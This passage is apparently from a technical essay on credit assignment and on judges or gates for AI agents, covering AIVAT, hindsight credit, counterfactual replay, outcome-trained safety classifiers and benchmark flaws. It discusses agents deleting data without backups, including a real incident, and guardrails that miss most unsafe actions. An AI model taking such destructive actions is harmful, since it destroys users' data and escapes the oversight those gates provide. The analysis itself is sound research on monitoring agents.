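In one version of the method, the result is a situation that the agent reaches later, and each later reward is weighted by the ratio minus 1. Suppose the agent receives the weather's 10 or -10 as a separate payment when the sun or rain comes. The weather doesn't change the probability that the agent chose A, so the ratio is 1 and the weather payment has a weight of 0. This leaves A's own payment minus the average payment, a difference of 0.5.

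In another version, the result is the total payoff z, and the action's credit is

[1 - π(a | h) / P(a | h, z)] × z

This is the corrected remainder from before, with the payoff as Φ. It requires that every possible payoff could have followed any of the actions. That would be true if the weather added an amount drawn from a bell curve, but it is false when the weather adds exactly 10 or -10. As a result, the credits average 0.5 after A, which is correct by coincidence, but 0 after B instead of -0.5.

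The mistake can be serious. Adding 100 to every payoff shouldn't change which action the agent prefers. But if the agent chooses A with probability p, the average credit after this addition would be 101(1 - p) for A and 100p for B. These are equal at p = 0.502, so the agent would settle there and choose B, the worse action, almost half the time.

### Learning what counts as luck

In the example, the weather is assumed to be independent of the action. Mesnard and colleagues discuss several ways to find information that is independent of the action when this can't simply be assumed. Sometimes an expert can supply it, for example by providing the opponent's hidden position in a computer game. Sometimes it can be recovered using a model of the environment. If A is known to pay 1 and the payoff after A is 11, the weather must have added 10. The weather inferred from the payoff and the action together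 does not reveal the action, even though the payoff itself does.

The main method does not use a model of the environment. One neural network takes the whole run as input and produces a summary that helps predict the payoff. Another is trained to predict the action from the history and this summary. Training penalizes any information in the summary that improves the prediction of the action.

Mesnard and colleagues tested their method on a task in which the agent sees a number between -10 and 10 and must choose the same number. Its reward is minus the squared error, plus random noise. It also receives feedback that mixes the number, its choice and the noise. A standard learning program did much worse as the noise increased, while theirs was largely unaffected. Its performance fell sharply when they weakened the penalty that limits how much the summary reveals about the action. An agent that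 put the raw feedback into its baseline would attribute its whole reward to chance, which they call a form of "learned helplessness". Hindsight scores used to train language-model agents could go wrong in the same way, since a next observation such as "deleted" reveals which command ran.

With very little noise, the method did worse than before, because the summary was never perfectly independent of the action and the agent attributed some of its own mistakes to luck. An imperfect estimate of luck is therefore most useful when luck has a large effect on outcomes.

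In another test, the agent could pick up a key in one room, collect ten apples in the next and use the key to open a door for a reward of 1. In each run the apples were worth either 1 or 10 apiece, which made the key's value hard to detect. The new method learned much faster than a standard program, which needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. Both versions of hindsight credit assignment did worse than the new method and struggled even when every apple was worth 1, a task the standard program solved perfectly. Mesnard and colleagues suggest this is because both versions depend heavily on accurate estimates of P(a | h, result).

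### Copying successful runs

Some programs, such as Decision Transformer, use the same probability more directly. They learn to predict the agent's action from the history and the result that followed. To act, they take a good result as input and choose the action that usually preceded it.

In the maintenance agent example, deleting the folder scores 10 if there is a backup and -400 if there isn't, while asking the owner always scores 8. Every past run that scored 10 was a deletion, so a program that learned from these runs and aimed for 10 would delete every folder, for an average score of -10.5. More data wouldn't help, because only deletions can score 10. The program would also do the same if the loss were 4 million instead of 400, because failed deletions don't affect its choice when it aims for 10.

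*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) makes this argument with a gambling game in which one action always pays 1 and two others pay random amounts. It shows that the actions in apparently optimal runs can be arbitrarily bad, and that such programs can reliably achieve only goals that don't depend on the environment's randomness. A score of 8 is such a goal for the maintenance agent, because asking earns 8 whether or not there is a backup. Another remedy would be to label each past run with the average result of its action instead of the actual result. Deletions would then be labeled -10.5, and a program aiming for the best label would ask.

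Hindsight credit assignment relies on the same probability but is less vulnerable to this mistake, because it multiplies the credit by the actual payoff. The occasional -400 therefore counts against deletion.

### Removing luck from poker results

In 2015, four professional poker players played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a forced bet). Professionals consider that margin huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) describe a way to separate skill from luck using far fewer hands.

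AIVAT starts with an estimate of the value of each situation in the game. Whenever the dealer deals a card, it averages the estimated value over all the cards that could have come and subtracts the estimated value for the card that did. It adds this correction to the final result, so getting a good card lowers a player's corrected winnings. Because the probabilities of the cards are known, the corrections average zero even if the estimates are poor.

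The weather example shows why the estimates needn't be accurate. Suppose someone thinks the weather adds 8 or -8 when it really adds 10 or -10. The corrected payoffs for A are then 3 on sunny days and -1 on rainy ones, which still average 1. The mean squared remainder is 4.25, which is worse than the 0.25 from a perfect estimate but much better than the 100.25 without a weather correction.

AIVAT also treats a player's own random choices as luck. Good poker players have to be unpredictable, so a program might bet 30% of the time in a given situation. Whether it bets in a particular hand is random and doesn't reflect the quality of its strategy. If the evaluator knows the strategy, AIVAT can correct for these choices just as it does for cards. It also averages over the other private cards the player could have held, because an opponent who couldn't see them would have acted the same way. The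 method therefore evaluates a strategy and can't show whether a particular bet was wise.

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, using one player's strategy. The standard deviation of the result per hand fell from about 26 chips to 8. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so an evaluator could reach the same conclusion with about a tenth as many. Burch and colleagues also prove that the estimate is unbiased, so players can't make themselves look better by adapting to the method.

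AIVAT has reversed the apparent result of at least one important experiment. Pluribus, a program that played against groups of five professionals, finished with an overall loss, but AIVAT indicated that it was better than the humans. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, accept that conclusion but show how someone could abuse the method. AIVAT is provably unbiased with any estimate of the situations' values, but only if the evaluator chooses the estimate before seeing the results.

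Kim and Sandholm took 10,000 of the Pluribus hands and adjusted the estimated values afterwards to make the corrected results vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to have won more than two big blinds per hand, when players regard a tenth of a big blind as an immense win rate. They can't all have won, because in poker one player's gain is another's loss. With other adjustments, Kim and Sandholm produced overwhelming statistical evidence that Pluribus had won and equally overwhelming evidence that it had lost. A judge can make the same mistake informally by deciding what was luck after seeing who won.

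### Credit for one actual run

An action's advantage measures its average effect, which is different from its role in the success of a particular run. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates the difference with a game in which the agent's first action leads to either a "skill" branch or a "luck" branch. On the skill branch, the agent earns 1 if its final action is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the luck branch, it earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever its final action. An agent that acts at random averages 0.5 on either branch, so the first action has an advantage of zero. But if the agent took the skill branch and then chose the right final action, its reward depended on both actions.

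Li and colleagues calculate credit by replaying the run with some of its actions replaced by ones from a baseline policy, usually the agent's own habits. The replay reuses what actually happened as long as the situation and the action match the original run, and otherwise draws new random events. The difference between the actual and replayed results measures the replaced actions' combined contribution. Li and colleagues divide this contribution among the actions using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain. An action's credit is how much the result changes, on average, when that action is replaced in addition to different sets of other actions. The credits add up to the difference between the actual result and a replay with every action replaced.

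Li and colleagues report that, of the methods they compared, only theirs gave the first action more credit on the skill run than on the luck run. Only their method and the advantage gave the final action no credit on the luck run.

They then tested whether these credits help an agent learn, using a 100-step version of the game in which only the first action and, on the skill branch, the last one matter. They ran each method 50 times at each noise level. Without added noise, several of the ten methods they compared matched or beat theirs. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, theirs did best. The replay doubled the number of steps per run, but the agent needed at most a quarter as many runs. In a related game with more noise, their method succeeded every time, compared with about 58% and 5% for two standard ones. But these are small artificial games, and the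 method needs a simulator that can restart from any point, which is rarely available for real-world events.

The credits also depend on the baseline policy. In a game where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in 13 steps, Li and colleagues first compared the agent with one that moves at random. All 13 steps received fairly similar credit, because a random agent could easily have gone wrong at any of them. They then used a baseline agent that always heads for its target but ignores walls. The steps after the door now received almost no credit, because the baseline agent would have taken them anyway. So a claim about how much an action contributed is incomplete unless it specifies what the agent would otherwise have done.

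### Would the weather have been the same?

A replay also needs an assumption about chance. Suppose the agent chose B on a rainy day and received -10. If it would have rained anyway, A would have yielded -9. But if choosing A meant the weather was drawn again, A would have yielded 11 or -9, with an average of 1. The table gives the credit for each day under both assumptions, measured against the agent's habit of choosing each action half the time.

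| Action and weather | Payoff | Credit if the weather stays the same | Average credit if a different action means new weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sunny | 11 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| A, rainy | -9 | 0.5 | -4.5 |
| B, sunny | 10 | -0.5 | 4.5 |
| B, rainy | -10 | -0.5 | -5.5 |

Li and colleagues assume that the random events following one action are independent of those that would have followed another. Their replay rule therefore gives the last column if the weather is unobserved noise. But an example in their appendix seems to assume the opposite. In it, a fair coin adds 0 or 100 to the reward, the action adds 0 or 1, and they say the action's effect is 1 with no variance. That is true only if the coin lands the same way whichever action the agent takes. A replay would include a new toss, unless the coin counts as part of the starting situation.

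They defend the assumption by saying it doesn't restrict which environments the method can handle. Any environment of the standard kind has a mathematical description in which the noise is independent, and the assumption "selects this representation". That is correct, but it also means observing the agent's choices and payoffs could never confirm the assumption.

Two programmers could each write the weather example as a computer game. One draws a single random number for each day's weather. The other draws two, one to use if the agent chooses A and one to use if it chooses B. In both games, sunny and rainy days are equally common after each action. Because the agent takes only one action a day, it could never learn from playing which game it is in, even though the games differ in what the weather would have been on a given day had it chosen the other action. Mesnard and colleagues make the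 general point that several causal models can fit the same data. Hájek, who denies there is any truth about how an untossed coin would have landed, might say that real chance events are like neither program.

Mesnard and colleagues prove that observations can identify what would have happened, given the later information Φ, if Φ is independent of the action and the causal model is "faithful". A faithful model has no statistical independence that arises only because the numbers happen to balance. This excludes the program with two draws, where the action affects the weather by determining which draw counts, and the action and the weather are statistically independent only because both draws have the same odds. But faithfulness is also an assumption that the agent's data can't confirm.

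If two agents who play on the same day always get the same weather despite choosing different actions, it would be unreasonable to insist that either would have had different weather by switching. Knowledge of how weather works supports the same conclusion. Someone who can identify and measure a source of luck can therefore often find good reasons to hold it fixed. Whether to hold the remaining, unmeasured randomness fixed is a matter of convention.

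This matters less for training an agent than for judging it on a single loss. Both credit columns average 0.5 for A and -0.5 for B, so an agent that learns from either will come to prefer A, though it will take longer with the noisier one. But the amount of a single rainy day's loss to hold against the agent is 0.5 under one assumption and 5.5 under the other, and the agent's past choices and payoffs can't show which assumption is right.

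## Classifiers that need the next observation

Every estimate of an action's contribution uses something that happened after the action. Such estimates are fine for training an agent between runs, but a company that wants to stop its maintenance agent from deleting the wrong folder needs to judge the command before it runs. Suppose the company has a classifier f(h, a, o') that takes the history, the delete command and the server's reply, and labels the deletion safe or harmful. The server replies only after the command runs, so the classifier can't label the deletion in time to prevent it.

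### What the missing reply rules out

A developer could try to turn this classifier into a gate by filling in the missing reply. The obvious way is to average the classifier's output over all possible replies, weighting each by its probability:

g(h, a) = Σ P(o' | h, a) × f(h, a, o')

The sum runs over every possible o', so g depends only on h and a and is a prospective judge. The same is true if the developer samples one reply from a model of the server. Such a gate may be useful, but it can be far less accurate than f. Suppose the server adds "no snapshot found" to its reply whenever there is no backup. A classifier that outputs 1 after that reply and 0 after any other will identify every harmful deletion. Before the command runs, its average output is 0.05 for every folder, a rate the company already knew.

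The classifier can't choose between actions either, because it needs the observation that follows each one. An agent deciding whether to delete a folder, compress it or ask the owner needs a score for all three options, but it will see the result of only the one it takes. Benchmarks for judges differ in whether the actions they label were executed. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that labels 5,634 executed steps, and compares it with one that labels 738 candidate actions that were never executed. The paper's own judge, which evaluates agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, describes each step by comparing screenshots from before and after the action, so it has no second screenshot for an action that never ran.

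Training software can get around this by running the same task several times from the same starting point and trying different actions each time, but a company can't do that with a live server.

### What nobody learns from a blocked action

If a gate blocks a deletion, the log will never show whether the deletion would have done harm. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017. One of their main examples was bail, where a judge has to release a defendant to find out whether they will fail to appear in court.

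Suppose the maintenance agent proposes deleting 1,000 folders. 800 are on the backup schedule, and all but 2 of those have a backup. The other 200 are not on the schedule, and 48 of those have no backup. So 950 of the 1,000 folders have a backup, as before. An operator checks the schedule, allows the 800 deletions and has the agent ask about the other 200 folders. The deletions have a total value of 7,180 and the questions 1,600, which adds up to 8,780.

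The log contains 800 deletions and only 2 losses because the operator used good judgement about which deletions to allow. If the log doesn't record what the operator checked, a developer who uses it to build an automatic gate will estimate the probability of a backup at 99.75%. Deleting is the better choice above 99.5%, so the new gate will allow every deletion, and the next 1,000 deletions will have a total value of -10,500.

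The log also doesn't show whether an operator is too cautious. Of the 200 blocked deletions, 152 would have been harmless. The operator in this example was still right to block them all, because preventing 48 losses matters far more than avoiding 152 needless questions. But an operator who blocked the deletion of 200 folders with good backups would leave the same kind of record, and one who blocked every deletion would never record a loss.

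The company could learn by allowing a random sample of the deletions it would normally block, but each would have an expected value of 0.76 × 10 - 0.24 × 400 = -88.4. Looking for the backup avoids that expected loss, and it works because the backup exists or doesn't regardless of whether anyone deletes the folder. If the gate had blocked an email to a customer, there would be no corresponding fact to look up.

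Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. If courts assign cases more or less at random, the most lenient judge will have released many people whom a stricter judge would have detained, and their outcomes are on record. Researchers can have an algorithm choose additional people to detain from those the lenient judge released, until the overall release rate matches the stricter judge's, and then compare the results. A company could do the same by randomly assigning proposed deletions to a lenient gate or a strict one. It would have to accept the lenient gate's extra losses and would still learn nothing about deletions that both gates block.

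### Undoing a step, or trying it on a copy

The next observation arrives too late to stop the action that produced it, but it may arrive in time to stop the following one. A judge can read the observation, notice that something has gone wrong and have the agent return to an earlier state. This works only if the observation shows the problem and the agent can reverse the step. In the PocketOS case, a single request did the damage, so stopping the agent's next command would not have saved the database.

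In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents gain from going back to an earlier point in a failed run. They took desktop tasks that the model EvoCUA-32B had failed, used another language model to find the step where the run went wrong, and replayed the saved actions to restart from different points. Resuming from some point within the run succeeded more often than starting over, especially when the agent had only one or two more tries.

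In those tests, the researchers restored the earlier state for the agent. Agents were much worse at restoring it themselves. Left to continue after an error, even the strongest rarely went back, and EvoCUA-32B did so successfully less than 1% of the time on average. Instructing agents to return to a particular earlier state raised the success rate by about 18 points on average. The effect on whole tasks was small and went both ways:

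| Model | Tasks completed without recovery | Tasks completed with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |

These are averages of two runs, and the variation between runs was about as large as the gains. Still, a poor attempt to undo a mistake could plausibly make things worse. In one example, the agent resumed as though a font menu were open when a terminal window was covering it.

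Screenshots can also miss damage. An agent that tidies a directory may silently overwrite files the user wanted, and a changed configuration file may leave the screen unchanged. Bang and colleagues therefore counted a recovery as successful only if the screenshot matched and the task still succeeded when they replayed the remaining actions of the original run. A judge whose next observation is a screenshot does not have the replay check.

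A company could instead run the command on a copy of the server. It would then see the result before anyone touches the real folder, so f can act as a gate if the copy behaves like the original. If the copy leaves out the backup system, it will return "deleted" and the company will learn nothing. Even a carefully made copy may behave differently from one run to the next. Bang and colleagues replayed successful runs three times in virtual machines and kept only the test cases that succeeded every time, about 64% of them.

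### One model as actor and judge

That leaves auditing finished runs and using the results for training, where the judge can have the next observation and everything after it. Liu and colleagues studied how much this helps by using the same models as both actor and judge. Three of their six models are "decision models", which return a choice or a score instead of text: JEV, Perplexity's Decider v1.2 and OpenAI's GPT Decisions. The other three are general language models used in the same way. They are GPT-6 Luna, prompted to write down its scores, and two versions of Qwen3.8-27B. One version was prompted like GPT-6 Luna, and the researchers calculated the other's scores from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

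All six models had trouble acting in ALFWorld, a simulated household, when one part of a task had to come before another. JEV completed 70.8% of tasks that required moving two objects in either order, but only 14.7% of tasks such as heating a mug and then putting it on a table. In 116 situations where the agent was at the destination with an object it still had to heat, cool or clean, JEV gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6% to actions toward the missing step. When the researchers removed the placement from the goal, JEV gave the missing step 77.6%. JEV could evidently identify the right step, but the easier placement drew probability away from it. Reminding the models to consider dependencies changed their success rates by between -2.8 and +5.2 points.

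As judges, the models scored actions in recorded runs. They saw either the whole run or only the part up to the action, without the observation that followed. The researchers removed explicit success labels and the agent's private reasoning. They asked the models either how likely the agent was to complete the task after taking the action, or whether the action had contributed usefully toward the goal. The second question included a reminder that later failure doesn't erase useful progress and later success doesn't make a detour useful.

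When the judge saw the whole run, its scores depended heavily on which question it was asked. In 462 runs, the researchers compared actions that achieved part of the goal with actions that changed nothing. On average, JEV scored the two kinds of action 0.66 and 0.30 when asked about contribution, but 0.63 and 0.58 when asked about success. All six models separated them better when asked about contribution. A judge that has seen how the run ended can give nearly the same answer about success at every step.

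They were still far from reliable. If a run had four actions that achieved part of the goal, for example, the researchers checked how many of them were among the four actions the judge scored highest. Decider v1.2 missed 36.5% of such actions, and GPT Decisions missed 50.2%.

### One more observation can mislead

As JEV was given more of the heated-mug run, its score for putting the mug away cold rose from 0.79 to 0.90, then fell to 0.60. The next observation confirmed that the mug was in the cabinet, but that was just the visible half of the goal. Only the later steps showed that the agent had to take the mug out again.

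The same problem occurred at other steps of that run. Adding the next observation moved JEV's score closer to its whole-run score for 4 of the 12 actions and further away for 6. The average distance was about 0.19 both before and after. The observation helped when it showed what mattered. For the action that heated the mug, it raised the score from 0.42 to 0.67, close to the whole-run score of 0.70. But for walking back to the cabinet with the hot mug, it lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.45, further from the whole-run score of 0.80.

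These differences would affect training. Liu and colleagues turn a score into credit by subtracting the average score and multiplying by 0.5. They average over several runs, but the effect is easy to see if we treat this run as the only one.

| What JEV saw | Credit for putting the mug away cold | Credit for opening the microwave |
|---|---|---|
| (h, a) | +0.14 | -0.15 |
| (h, a, o') | +0.17 | -0.19 |
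| the whole run | -0.01 | +0.07 |

With either of the shorter inputs, JEV's scores would encourage the agent's mistake and discourage the step that corrected it. Adding the next observation would make both scoring errors slightly worse.

### Training with the judge's scores

Liu and colleagues used JEV's scores to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, as an agent. They started with GRPO, a common training method in which the agent attempts each task several times (eight here). Every action in an attempt receives the same credit, based on how that attempt's result compares with the others. They added JEV's credit for each action to this shared credit. They also used WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. The table gives the percentage of tasks the trained agent completed.

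| What JEV saw | What JEV was asked | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without JEV | | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| the run up to the action | will the task succeed? | 79.0 | 67.7 |
| the run up to the action | did the action help? | 78.3 | 66.6 |
| the whole run | will the task succeed? | 69.3 | 68.3 |
| the whole run | did the action help? | 82.9 | 71.4 |

The best combination raised success on ALFWorld by about 10 points, although JEV itself could complete only 42.9% of those tasks. The gains were largest on tasks where order matters. The agent reached 86.8% on these, at least 6.9 points more than with the other combinations. A larger agent, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 77.6% to 83.8%. Scoring every action cost between $22 and $30 per training run.

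Liu and colleagues conclude that a model that acts poorly can still teach well because it sees the consequences that an actor has to anticipate. Their comparison between actor and teacher supports the claim that a poor actor can teach well, but the evidence that hindsight is the reason is weaker. Scores from a judge that saw nothing after the action already produced a gain of 6.2 points on ALFWorld and 10.9 on WebShop, so seeing the whole run added less than 4 points on each. The figures for GRPO alone also come from an earlier paper. The researchers tested each trained agent with three random seeds, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. They also didn't train an agent with scores based on the history, action and next observation alone, so we don't know whether the mistakes in the mug example would have done any harm.

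Wan and colleagues provide further evidence that a hindsight judge can be useful in training. They trained agents on desktop tasks, using either the benchmark's programmed success checks or their judge's scores as the reward. Across two models and three kinds of task, success on new tasks was 3.3 points higher with the judge's rewards, a difference of about 2.9 standard errors. However, their default method averages the step scores into a single reward for the whole run, which doesn't show which steps were good. The judge would not have been a reliable guide to that anyway, since on the researchers' deliberately difficult benchmark it found only 33% of the erroneous steps, and only 45% of the steps it flagged were erroneous.

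### Steps that were reasonable at the time

To measure such a judge, people must first decide what counts as an erroneous step. Suppose the maintenance agent is justifiably 99.9% sure that a backup exists. Deleting the folder then has an expected value of 9.59, compared with 8 for asking. One time in 1,000 the company will still lose its data, and a reviewer must decide whether to label the deletion an error.

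*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a definition that seems to make it a classifier that needs the next observation. A step in a failed run is decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place and correct steps afterwards. The critical error is the earliest decisive step. If an agent deleted a company's data instead of asking first, the deletion would probably be decisive, because the company would still have its data if the agent had asked.

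But their method, TrajDebug, adds a condition to avoid counting reasonable decisions as errors. A language model examines each step together with the record up to that point. It may report an error only if it can quote both the mistaken commitment and what that commitment contradicts, such as an instruction or an earlier observation. TrajDebug has a separate category for reasonable actions to which the environment responded abnormally. An unexpectedly missing backup would probably belong there. TrajDebug uses later steps only after this check, to establish whether the agent corrected the error and whether the error contributed to the failure.

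In one example, an airline customer with $200 to spend asks an agent to change a booking. At step 25 of 49, the agent offers to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class, although its instructions say that all flights in a booking must be in the same class. The payment fails repeatedly, and the agent hands the customer over to a human. A reader can tell that step 25 was a mistake without knowing about the failed payments, but the failures help show that it mattered more than an earlier mistake, when the agent forgot a $30 insurance fee.

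The distinction between making an error and causing the failure matters because failed runs contain many errors. Qi and colleagues had three people label 50 failed runs and found 381 errors. The benchmarks listed about 50 of these as critical, and the agent later repaired 62% of the rest.

Bang and colleagues' error detector follows the opposite rule. Under its instructions, it should flag an action that "seemed reasonable at the time" if a later step reveals that the action led to a wrong state. That makes sense for recovery, because getting an agent back on course requires finding where it went off, even if no one could have known better. Used as a grade, though, the same label would show outcome bias, since it would mark the well-founded deletion as an error only in the one case out of 1,000 that went badly.

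Neither approach is good at catching reckless actions that happen to turn out fine. If the agent deletes folders when it is only 95% sure of a backup, 95 out of 100 deletions will leave no visible problem for Bang and colleagues' detector to flag. TrajDebug analyzes only failed runs, so it would not examine those 95. It might also miss the other five, because an agent that takes a bad risk doesn't necessarily contradict anything in the record, and if no instruction mentions backups, there may be nothing to quote against the agent.

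The people who label such runs usually know how they ended. For their benchmark of 486 failed runs, Qi and colleagues gave annotators the whole run, the outcome, details of the requirements the agent had failed to meet, and three language models' suggestions about where the error was. Annotators had to cite evidence for each mistake, which should limit hindsight bias, but we can't tell by how much without a group that judged the same steps before learning the outcome.

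Finding the critical error remains hard even with these rules. Averaged over seven sets of runs, TrajDebug identified the exact step 34% of the time, compared with 26% when the researchers simply prompted the same model to find it. Still, when an agent received TrajDebug's diagnoses before retrying tasks it had failed, its average success rate rose from 78% to 89%. Diagnoses from simple prompting raised it to 87%, so a rough idea of what went wrong can apparently help an agent.

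### Labels that give away the answer

A judge can score well on a benchmark without comparing the steps of a run. Some benchmark designers create failures by making an agent err at a chosen step, so they know for certain, and with little effort, which step is faulty. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined one such benchmark, Who&When Pro. They trained a simple classifier that counts words and scores each step separately, so it can't detect that a step contradicts an earlier one. In 311 runs from one household agent, it found the faulty step every time. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found it 59% of the time.

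These runs also contained a clue that only a hindsight judge could see. The designers had inserted the error by adding an instruction at one step and then resuming the run, and the resumed steps contained no written reasoning. As a result, the agent's reasoning stopped right after the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two language models on these labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the smaller model's score fell by about 98 points and the larger one's by 31 to 36. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. A developer who looked only at the original scores would have picked one of the fine-tuned judges.

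Inserted errors are also a poor test of how a judge treats reasonable decisions, since the designers meant them to be mistakes. Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with failures that agents produced on their own, which are the kind a company auditing its own agents will face. A classifier that counts the words in the current step tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% overall. It was right on 66% of the inserted errors, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1, but on only 20% of the natural failures, compared with 55% for GPT-4.1.

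## Classifiers trained on outcomes but used before the action

Developers can train a gate on the replies and outcomes of past commands, even though it is applied to a new command before there is any reply. They take commands that agents have already run, label each one using everything that happened afterwards, and train a classifier whose only inputs are the preceding history and the proposed command.

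### What the labels teach

Let y be 1 if a recorded deletion turned out to be harmful and 0 if it didn't. During training, the classifier outputs a number q between 0 and 1. A common penalty is -log q when y is 1 and -log(1 - q) when y is 0. If a fraction p of the cases with the same history and action were harmful, the average penalty is

-p log q - (1 - p) log(1 - q)

This is lowest when q = p. The classifier's best possible output is therefore P(y = 1 | h, a), the probability of the hindsight label given what was known before the action. A larger model can't improve on it, because two deletions with the same history give any classifier the same input, even if only one of them destroyed data.

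Labels based on outcomes are safer for training a classifier than for grading an agent's actions, where they lead to outcome bias. A classifier trained on 100 identical deletions, 95 labelled harmless and 5 harmful, learns a risk of 5%, which is what a well-informed person would have estimated beforehand. The luck in individual labels averages out, as long as the log includes the deletions that an earlier check blocked.

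### Why 95% accuracy isn't enough

If the developers train the classifier for accuracy, it will output whichever label is more probable, which for the maintenance agent's folders is always "harmless". It will be right 95 times in 100, the best possible accuracy with this information, but an agent that follows it will lose an average of 10.5 points per folder. A classifier that always output "harmful" would be right only 5 times in 100, but an agent that followed it would always ask, and so gain 8 points per folder.

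The remedy is to keep the classifier's probability and combine it with the stakes. Deleting beats asking only if the agent is more than 99.5% sure of a backup, so the classifier's estimate of the risk has to be below 2/410, or about 0.5%. An estimate of 5% is about ten times too high. If losing the data counted as a loss of only 20, the limit would be 2/30, or about 6.7%, and the agent should delete at 5%. The company can change the stakes this way without retraining the classifier.

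However, the probability has to be accurate when it is small, and that takes a lot of data. Even if a certain kind of deletion had never done harm, the developers would need to see a little over 600 of them to be 95% confident that the risk was below the limit. A classifier that estimates the risk at 0.2% when it is actually 0.8% will score very well on most measures and still lead to the wrong action.

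Developers often make this harder by balancing the labels, so that the classifier trains on more of the rare cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 folders, 2 of the 800 on the backup schedule and 48 of the other 200 had no backup. A classifier trained on the natural mixture will estimate the risks for these two groups at 0.25% and 24%, so the agent will do what the careful operator did and gain 8,780. If the developers instead count each harmful case 19 times, so that both labels are equally common, the estimated risk for a scheduled folder rises to 38/836, or 4.5%. The agent will then ask about all 1,000 folders and gain 8,000. To correct this, the developers have to divide the classifier's odds by 19.

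Stakes also affect which of two imperfect gates is better. *OSGuard* compares two that use Claude Sonnet 4.5, one that simply prompts the model and one that uses a guardrail method called DeAction. Of every 100 unsafe actions, the prompted model flagged 48 and DeAction 21, so both missed more than half. DeAction's flags were correct slightly more often (82% of the time, compared with 77%). These figures imply about 14 false alarms per 100 unsafe actions for the prompted model and 5 for DeAction. With the folder's stakes, where a missed loss subtracts 408 points and a needless question subtracts 2, catching 27 more unsafe actions is clearly worth nine or ten more false alarms.

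### The Agent-Editing World Model

*Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that search the web, work in a Linux terminal or write software. Its model, AEWM, predicts whether a proposed action will contribute to the task, rather than what the next observation will be.

Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5, attempted many tasks, and only the successful runs were labelled. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read each of these runs from beginning to end and labelled every action. An action is "critical" if it is on the direct path to the solution, such as finding the decisive source or making the repair that worked. It is "exploratory" if it is off that path but usefully tested or ruled out a possibility. It is "noisy" if it added little or nothing, or misled the agent.

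Under the instructions for terminal tasks, a command's value doesn't depend on whether it succeeded. A command that fails because a tool is missing can count as exploratory if the agent learns from the error and changes its approach. Repeating a command unchanged counts as noisy, and so does a successful check of something the agent already knew. The rule is sensible, but the labels still depend on luck. Sun and colleagues say that an action that looked reasonable isn't necessarily useful, so two identical searches could receive different labels because only one returned something informative.

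For each action, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote reasoning that leads to the label, and AEWM learned to write such reasoning before its verdict. The reasoning may use only what was known before the action. If it mentioned that the search had found the right page, AEWM would learn to describe results that aren't available before the action. A check therefore rejected any example that included later information or scored below 3 out of 4 on any of five criteria, such as whether the reasoning supported the label.

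That filter can remove leaked facts, but it works less well on labels that nobody could have predicted. Suppose 5 of 100 identical deletions receive a bad label because there was no backup. Nothing in the history distinguishes those five from the other 95, so the paragraph will either contain an invented reason or fail the check as unsupported. If the filter rejects four of the five, the classifier will be trained on one bad result in 96 and learn a risk of about 1% instead of 5%. This may hardly matter for a judge of wasted searches, but developers who want a reliable probability of harm should filter the reasoning without discarding the labels.

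AEWM started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized language model. It was trained first on about 52 billion tokens of runs and labelled examples, and then on 120,000 selected examples. Half of these trained it to judge actions, and the other half to replace noisy actions with better ones.

### How well it judges

The researchers tested AEWM on 3,000 decisions, a third from each kind of task. They used only decisions that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had labelled the same way three times, and had GPT-5.6 Sol review them. They gave the judges the task, the tools, the history and the proposed action. The table includes macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, weighted equally. Each F1 score combines how many of a label's cases the judge finds with how often the judge is right when it uses that label.

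| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| AEWM | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.8% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.9% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 56.2% | 54.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.2% | 53.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 48.8% | 45.1% |

A judge that always answered "noisy" would be right 45.5% of the time.

Probably the most revealing result is that DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced only 61% of its own labels once it no longer had access to what happened next. Some of the information behind the labels was evidently unavailable before the action, which also limits what AEWM can achieve. AEWM's lead of 10.6 points in macro-F1 shows that training helps a great deal, but part of that lead may come from learning how DeepSeek-V4-Pro distinguishes "critical" from "exploratory" rather than from predicting consequences better.

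The test also contains a higher proportion of noisy actions than some real runs do. In the test, AEWM flagged 82% of the noisy actions and about 17% of the useful ones, the second figure being implied by its reported precision. In the terminal runs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled, only 25% of the actions were noisy. If AEWM made mistakes at the same rates there, about 38% of the actions it flagged would be useful, compared with 20% in the test.

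### What the agents gained

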